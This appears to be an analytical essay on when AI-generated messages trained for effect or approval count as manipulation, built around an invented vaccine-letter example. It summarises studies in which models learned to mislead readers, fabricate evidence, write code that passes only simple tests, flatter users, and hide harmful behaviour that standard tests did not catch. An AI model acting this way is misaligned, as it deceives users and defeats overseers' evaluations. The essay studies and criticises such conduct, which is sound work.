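| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 11% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 75% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 83% |

When the phone does support 5G, the training explains only about one in ten of the "Yes, it supports 5G" replies, because the model would nearly always have said so anyway. When the phone doesn't, the training explains most of them. This fits the view that inheritance depends on the feature and the situation, and not simply on which model wrote the message. However, the figures depend on how accurately a language model sorted the replies, and because they are probabilities, they can't show whether training caused the claim in a particular reply.

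Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had lost track of the facts or had only stopped reporting them. They asked it the same questions in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims, so it is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting what it believed.

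The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained, by contrast, also became worse at recognising that the claims they made up were false. This difference doesn't affect whether a message inherits the purpose of its model's training, because in both experiments false claims became more common as the training rewarded their effect on a listener.

### Whether a feature is there because it worked

Comparing a model before and after training shows that a feature became more common, but not why. To find out why, researchers can retrain the model, changing only the reward.

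In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model that read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The training used reward models that imitated human approval. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. They approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent, and with another from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The model had invented evidence before the training too, but its inventions were more convincing afterwards.

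When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled readers far less often. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, since the researchers hadn't rewarded it for arguing well. This is good evidence that the other version developed its convincing style because that style won approval.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to write computer programs. They rewarded it whenever a program passed the two simplest tests, because the people checking the programs relied mostly on simple tests. Ten students then accepted 47.9 percent of the wrong programs, up from 29.6 percent before this training. The programs had also become harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The programs inherited the purpose of passing simple tests. But the reward did not depend on readability,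 so the loss of readability was probably a by-product, even though it also helped to mislead the students.

### Effects that a general comparison misses

The comparison has to use requests like the one in question. Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy experiment in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the background notes on these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change.

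An investigator who compared the two versions on typical users would therefore have found almost no change. To learn what Edith's letter inherits, she would need to compare letters written to people like Edith, and she might not know which details about Edith matter. She would also need access to both versions of the model, which few people outside the company that trained it will have.

### The overreach objection

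Most chatbots have had some training on human approval. If everything they write inherits the purpose of that training, then a chatbot that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia does so to be liked. Klenk acknowledges that his own view might imply that generative AI is necessarily manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. Dropping the training on approval wouldn't solve the problem, since models first learn from existing text, which includes advertisements and slogans that people kept using because they worked.

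One reply is that a message can inherit its model's training purpose by degrees. If a model answered "Canberra" 98 percent of the time before the training and 99 percent after, the training accounts for about one such answer in a hundred. The degree also varies with the setting. Liang and colleagues report that paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8 percent in the shop but only 7.9 percent across 2,400 broader scenarios.

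But how much a message owes to training can't alone determine whether it is manipulative. A chatbot may begin with "Great question!" almost entirely because it was trained on approval, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

### Approval, agreement and understanding

Which effect the training rewarded matters more. Developers could train a model on whether readers liked a message, whether it changed their minds, or how well they did on a quiz about it. Training on quiz results also selects habits for their effect on people, but the effect is that readers understand what the message tells them, which is close to what Klenk asks of legitimate influence. That defence doesn't apply to the office's model, which was trained on bookings.

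Training on approval is harder to judge, because people approve of messages for both good and bad reasons. The approval also usually comes from the person who requested the message. If the clerk had asked an ordinary chatbot to write the letter to Edith, its training would have suited it to pleasing him, and the letter would have inherited no purpose towards her. The letter would have inherited one if the chatbot had been trained on ratings from clerks who favored the letters they thought would get the most bookings.

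Training a model on users' approval can also teach it to agree with them, even if no one planned that. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

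According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the new model seemed slightly off, but good ratings in trials with users persuaded OpenAI to release it. Users' approval therefore helped both to shape the model and to get it released. The office chose Ben's letter in much the same way, except that OpenAI was choosing an author rather than a message. This explanation comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can check it by retraining the model without the new reward. But it is consistent with the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model trained on ratings learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

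### A definition that counts only what training rewards

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition of manipulation that avoids much of the overreach. On their definition, a language model's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the model, and one of the following causes the response:

- the message bypassed her rational deliberation,
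- it gave her a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unfitting emotion, or
- it put her under pressure, because the model would impose some cost on her for not complying.

A response benefits the model if it is the sort of thing the training objective rewards. The model doesn't need to intend anything. If the model misleads someone in a way that its training doesn't reward, Kenton and colleagues call that an error. They think the distinction is useful because errors have many causes, while developers control what they reward.

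On this definition, the answer about Canberra isn't manipulative, even if the user approves of it, because nothing has gone wrong in the user's mind. Edith's letter isn't manipulative either, provided she weighed its reasons. If it had contained the misleading sentence that frightened Clara, it would have been manipulative, since the training rewarded bookings. The same sentence from an ordinary chatbot would probably have been an error. This matches the usual verdict on Dora's doctor, who misled her patient by accident, though it may seem too lenient, since Edith would have been just as frightened.

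The definition has a gap because it covers what the training rewards but not whether the training produced the wording. Suppose the clerk mistypes a figure in his notes, the model copies it into the letter, and the exaggerated risk scares Edith into booking. The training rewarded bookings, so the letter counts as manipulative under the definition, even though the model would have copied the figure before the training too. A stricter version could add the before-and-after test.

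Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad in another way. It would cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and perhaps a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener. They prefer a broad definition because they want to know about every such influence, including beneficial ones.

### Whether later training removes the purpose

A developer might also reply that later training replaces the earlier purpose. Suppose the office later trains its model on how well patients understand its letters, and the line about a dose stays in because it tells them clearly when to come. The line is then there for a new reason, as Ben's letter would be if a doctor took it over and decided for herself to keep it.

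Later training can change a model's habits. Williams and colleagues began with a model that already had safety training, and a few rounds of user feedback overcame much of it. When they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training, up to three-quarters of the data, the chatbot therapist still gave nearly as much harmful encouragement as before. Its scores on standard tests improved, so it looked safer than it was.

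They also tried using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This worked in some settings, but in one where a chatbot made bookings for users, the filter removed only the lies it could detect. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and learned to talk users out of booking instead. These measures ran alongside the training on user feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what long honesty training could do afterwards. But it does suggest that developers can't assume a habit has lost its old purpose just because they have trained the model on something else.

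### A second model trained on the first

Suppose another company has the office's model write 10,000 letters and trains a second model to imitate them. Nobody has measured how patients react to the second model's letters. But if the second model ends a letter with the line about a dose, it does so because the first model did, and the first model used the line because it got bookings. The case is much like that of the village clinic that photocopied Ben's letter, even if the second company chose the letters only because they were cheap.

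The second model may be bad at persuading people, but on Millikan's theory the line can keep its function even if it no longer works.

An investigator would have to run the before-and-after test on both models to trace the line back to the patients. Suppose imitation explains 90 percent of the second model's uses of the line, and training on bookings explains 95 percent of the first model's. If the two shares are independent, the first model's training on bookings explains about 86 percent of the second model's uses.

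This can also happen by accident. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues expected that developers would soon be training models on web text written by other models. After several rounds of this, the earlier models may no longer exist, in which case nobody could run the test. By then, people and models may end clinic letters with the line about a dose because it is customary, not because it gets bookings. A patient who received it would then have no more reason to complain about its history than about the history of "Yours sincerely".

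## Messages selected for accuracy as well as effect

Few organisations choose messages for their effect alone. Even the office that sent Ben his letter had a clerk copy the facts from a medical leaflet, and most companies check their claims, at least to avoid lawsuits. Anyone who objects to Ben's letter therefore has to decide how much of the objection still applies when the sender also selects for accuracy. That depends partly on how the sender combines accuracy and effect.

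In an invented example, a vaccine cuts illness from 20 cases per 1,000 people to 10. The outreach office tests three letters about the vaccine on patients, and a fact-checker rates each letter for accuracy out of 100.

| Letter | Claim about the vaccine | Patients who book | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It halves your risk | 34% | 90 |
| B | It prevents 10 cases in every 1,000 people | 28% | 100 |
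| C | It stops the disease | 40% | 0 |

Letter A loses ten points because it is true but leaves out how common the illness is.

### Four ways to combine them

The office can discard the inaccurate letters and send the most effective one that remains. This filter removes C, and A then beats B by six points.

The office can instead find the most effective letter first and check only that one. C wins the test but fails the check. If the office then works down the ranking until a letter passes, it still ends up sending A, because both procedures select the highest-scoring letter that can pass. Checking afterwards takes less work, but the patients in the test have already received C. The office may also be tempted to reword C instead of dropping it. "It helps stop the disease" would pass many fact-checks and might leave readers with much the same impression as the original.

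Neither procedure is safe if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 200 letters are exaggerated and the checker catches 95 of them. Five of the remaining 105 letters are exaggerated, and if exaggeration makes a letter more effective than any honest one, one of those five will be selected. A long search will usually find a false letter that the checker misses, just as it finds a convincing letter for a useless supplement.

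The office could also add the two measures together, with a weight w on accuracy:

score = percentage who book + w × accuracy rating

C wins if w is below about 0.07, B wins if it is above 0.6, and A wins in between. Somebody has to choose w, and the facts about the vaccine don't determine the right value. If w is low, a false message can win by persuading enough patients. At a w of 0.1, A beats C by 43 to 40, but C would win if it got 44 percent of patients to book. If w is 1, C could not win even if every patient booked, but a slightly distorted message still could. A would beat B if it got 39 percent of patients to book.

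Finally, the office could choose the best explanation and look at bookings only to break a tie. A doctor would probably prefer B, since it alone tells patients how much they stand to gain. The office might then use bookings to choose between B and a rewording of it, such as "10 fewer people in every 1,000 will fall ill". It is hard to decide which explanations are equally good, though. If the office treats all true letters as equally good, the tie-break works exactly like the filter, and the office sends A.

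### True sentences and a false picture

A patient who reads that the vaccine halves her risk still has to guess what the risk is. If she thinks 400 people in 1,000 would otherwise fall ill, she will conclude that the vaccine prevents 200 cases in every 1,000, which is 20 times the true number. The letter that frightened Clara misled her in the same way, without a false sentence. A fact filter can't catch this, because it checks sentences and the mistake is in the reader's conclusion. Choosing the message that gets more bookings can make this worse, since A may beat B because readers overestimate what the vaccine does.

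The office could screen letters by what readers believe after reading them. It could ask a sample of readers how many cases the vaccine prevents in every 1,000 people, and drop a letter unless most answer between 5 and 20. A and C would fail, and B would pass. The office might then try "It halves your risk, from 20 in 1,000 to 10", which could pass while keeping much of A's appeal.

This filter can reject a letter that makes readers' beliefs more accurate. If people who have read nothing guess 300, a letter that brings the guess down to 200 has informed them a little, but it fails. The office could require only that a letter leave readers closer to the truth than before, but then A might pass wherever people greatly overestimate the illness. The office also chooses the questions, so readers might answer correctly about cases prevented and know nothing of a common side effect. And if the office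 adds "Don't let your grandchildren down" to B, readers' beliefs about the vaccine may stay accurate even if they agree to it out of guilt.

### Whether accuracy costs persuasion

The office loses bookings by sending B instead of A, but accuracy doesn't always make a message less effective. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. To find out why, they removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

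In the first experiment, people's confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points after a conversation in which the AI argued against it with reasons and evidence. When the researchers told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, confidence fell by 11.6 points. When they told it to persuade without evidence or argument, the AI used stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11, and confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

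Giving up the aim of persuading therefore did not detectably reduce the effect, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. The instruction to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and precise claims, so it isn't clear which mattered most. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a conversation, so facts can probably make a letter persuasive too.

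The AI in those conversations mostly argued for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 American participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and an automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false. A standard version of GPT-4o that was allowed to lie raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against one.

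The researchers then told the model to aim to be both accurate and persuasive. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them now raised it by only about 4.6. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, its arguments had 64 percent of their earlier effect. By rough arithmetic, about three points of the seven-point drop in the effect of arguing for the theories came from noncompliance and about four from weaker arguments.

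The effect that remained seems to have come largely from true claims arranged to mislead. When the model promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Yet even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and a single sentence in letter A shows the same gap between the two. People's approval is no safeguard either, since in an experiment with a version of GPT-4o with its safety training removed, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

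Requiring accuracy makes a message only slightly less persuasive when the evidence supports the conclusion, and much less persuasive when it doesn't. This fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that false claims didn't make their chatbots more persuasive. Ben's vaccine is an intermediate case, since the conclusion is sound but the accurate figure is less exciting than "halves your risk".

Models vary a great deal in whether they respect such a constraint. Costello and colleagues later gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied, and between 41 and 89 percent of their claims were false.

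### Training a model for both

A sender can also ask for accuracy while selecting only for effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They prompted the models to stay faithful to a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. But the training kept whichever message a simulated audience preferred and did not reward accuracy. Another language model played the audience, as characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

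After training on social media posts, one of the models won 57.5 percent of its contests against its untrained version. The share of its posts with figures that weren't in the article rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. El and Zou report this as a rise of 188.6 percent. Like "halves your risk", that is true but leaves out the absolute change, which was about three posts in 100. The other model's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Both models misrepresented products more often and used more populist language after training.

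El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. Two of their three headline comparisons combine results from different training runs. For example, the 6.3 percent gain in sales came from one training method and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from the other. Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, so the gains were not confined to the simulation. The evidence suggests that competing for an audience can reduce accuracy even when the prompt asks for it, but usually by a few points and not always.

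The simulated prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained eroded much further, and the researchers tried several ways to prevent it. They define aligned persuasion as the greatest shift in belief that a model can achieve while staying above a minimum standard of conduct, which amounts to a filter, but they trained the prosecutors on a weighted score. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 prohibited strategies that a prosecutor used, such as false information or threats. Moving the juror from a 10 percent chance of convicting to certainty earned 0.9, so three prohibited strategies cancelled the largest possible gain. The penalty counted each strategy only once per trial, so a prosecutor who had invented one fact could invent five more without further penalty.

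The penalty more than halved the number of prohibited strategies per trial, but it also limited persuasion. With it, training increased the shift in the juror's belief by 27 percent for the smaller model and 26 percent for the larger one. The gains had been far larger without the penalty and with a simpler prompt. Showing the models honest speeches by GPT-5.4-mini before the training improved both results. The penalty mainly reduced coercive strategies, while falsehood and misrepresentation were harder to remove.

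Instructions alone did little to change the models' behaviour. Wei and colleagues gave some prosecutors definitions of every prohibited strategy, and their written reasoning often indicated that they knew the rules, but their speeches still broke them as training went on. Models trained to recognise their own fabrications became almost perfect at it but used about as many prohibited strategies as before. Only the penalty gave the models a reason to avoid falsehoods they could recognise.

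### How much of the objection is left

Under the strictest rule, any selection for effect taints a message. Letter A is tainted because the office chose it for its bookings after the filter had removed C. The reworded version of B is also tainted if the office used bookings only to break the tie, although it gives patients an explanation as good as any the office had. Hardly any message would pass this rule, since nearly every careful writer sometimes chooses the livelier of two equally good sentences.

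Perhaps selection for effect counts against a letter only if it changed which letter the office sent. Applying this rule requires knowing what the office would have done without the booking figures. If its doctor would have picked B, selection for effect counts against A. If the office would have drawn lots between A and B, A had an even chance of being sent anyway. Selection for effect still counts against the reworded B under this rule, because the booking figures did change that choice. It would be more sensible to ask whether selection for effect gave the patient a worse letter than she would otherwise have had.

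The share of the selection that was for effect can't measure what is wrong with letter A, because the office can reduce that share by adding nonsense to the pile. In the bits used earlier for best-of-n selection, the filter cuts three letters to two, which is about 0.6 bits, and bookings cut two to one, which is one bit, so effect accounts for 63 percent of the selection. If the office first drops B as the least effective letter and then drops C as false, it still sends A, but effect's share falls to 37 percent. If it filters first but adds 97 absurdly false letters to the original three, the filter removes them all and patients still receive A, but effect's share falls to 15 percent.

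The remaining rule ignores selection for effect if accuracy had strict priority, so that no number of bookings could make up for a loss of accuracy. This gives the right verdict on the tie-break. But if accuracy only means that each sentence is true, A passes, even though its readers may be wrong by a factor of 20. The rule is much better if priority goes to the accuracy of the picture readers end up with, because then A fails and both versions of B pass. Even this version permits the line about letting your grandchildren down, so the sender also has to give priority to not pressuring people. The rule then requires the sender to put everything a conscientious adviser cares about ahead of bookings, which is demanding but still allows the sender to care about results.

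### Mixed motives in employment law

American courts have faced a similar question about employers with both good and bad reasons for a decision. Fred Doyle, a teacher in Ohio, told a radio station about a memo from his principal on how teachers should dress. He had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board cited both incidents when it didn't renew his contract. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a teacher must first show that constitutionally protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board can then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The Court reasoned that without this defense, a weak employee could make his job safer by saying something protected.

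In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had put Ann Hopkins's bid for partnership on hold. Some partners complained that she was harsh with staff, but there were also comments that she was not feminine enough, and one partner advised her to wear make-up and jewellery. The Court again allowed the employer to escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering her sex. Congress changed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer now breaks the law if sex was a motivating factor, but if it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it doesn't have to pay damages or give the employee the job.

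The 1977 rule resembles the view that selection for effect counts only if it changed the choice. Under the 1991 law, an employer is at fault if the bad motive played any role, but what it owes depends on whether the motive made a difference. The rules for letters treat fault and what is owed as one question. A critic could instead follow the 1991 law and say that the office was at fault for testing letters on bookings, but owes Ben no apology if he would have received the same letter anyway.

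Once the employee has shown that the bad motive played a part, the law also sensibly requires the employer to prove that the motive didn't change the decision. It is fair to ask the office to show that it would have sent A without the booking figures, because the office knows which letters it rejected and why, and its patients don't.

But sex should carry no weight in a decision about partnership, whereas a clinic should care whether patients act on its letters, because an accurate letter can't protect patients who don't read it. So the idea that giving the motive any role is a fault doesn't apply well to letters.

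### What counts as decisive

Klenk thinks influence is manipulative unless revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in how the influencer chooses the means. He describes manipulators as "completely indifferent" to how they achieve their ends. An office that filters out C isn't completely indifferent, so it's unclear whether the office is manipulative on his view.

If the aim of revealing reasons has to settle every choice of wording, the office manipulates patients even when it uses bookings to choose between two versions of B, which is hard to believe. If that aim only has to be able to rule letters out, a filter for truth might be enough, and the office wouldn't be manipulating patients by sending A. The most plausible reading is that revealing reasons has to take priority whenever it conflicts with effect. On that reading, an office that sends A for the extra bookings manipulates patients,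 because A conceals how strong their reason for vaccination is. An office that sends either version of B doesn't, because B reveals it.

On this reading, the office must accept six fewer bookings for every 100 letters. If it writes to 100,000 patients, that means 6,000 fewer vaccinations and about 60 more cases of illness. Someone could agree that A is manipulative and still think the office ought to send it. But the office should first try the letter that gives both the halving and the numbers, which might recover most of those bookings without misleading anyone.
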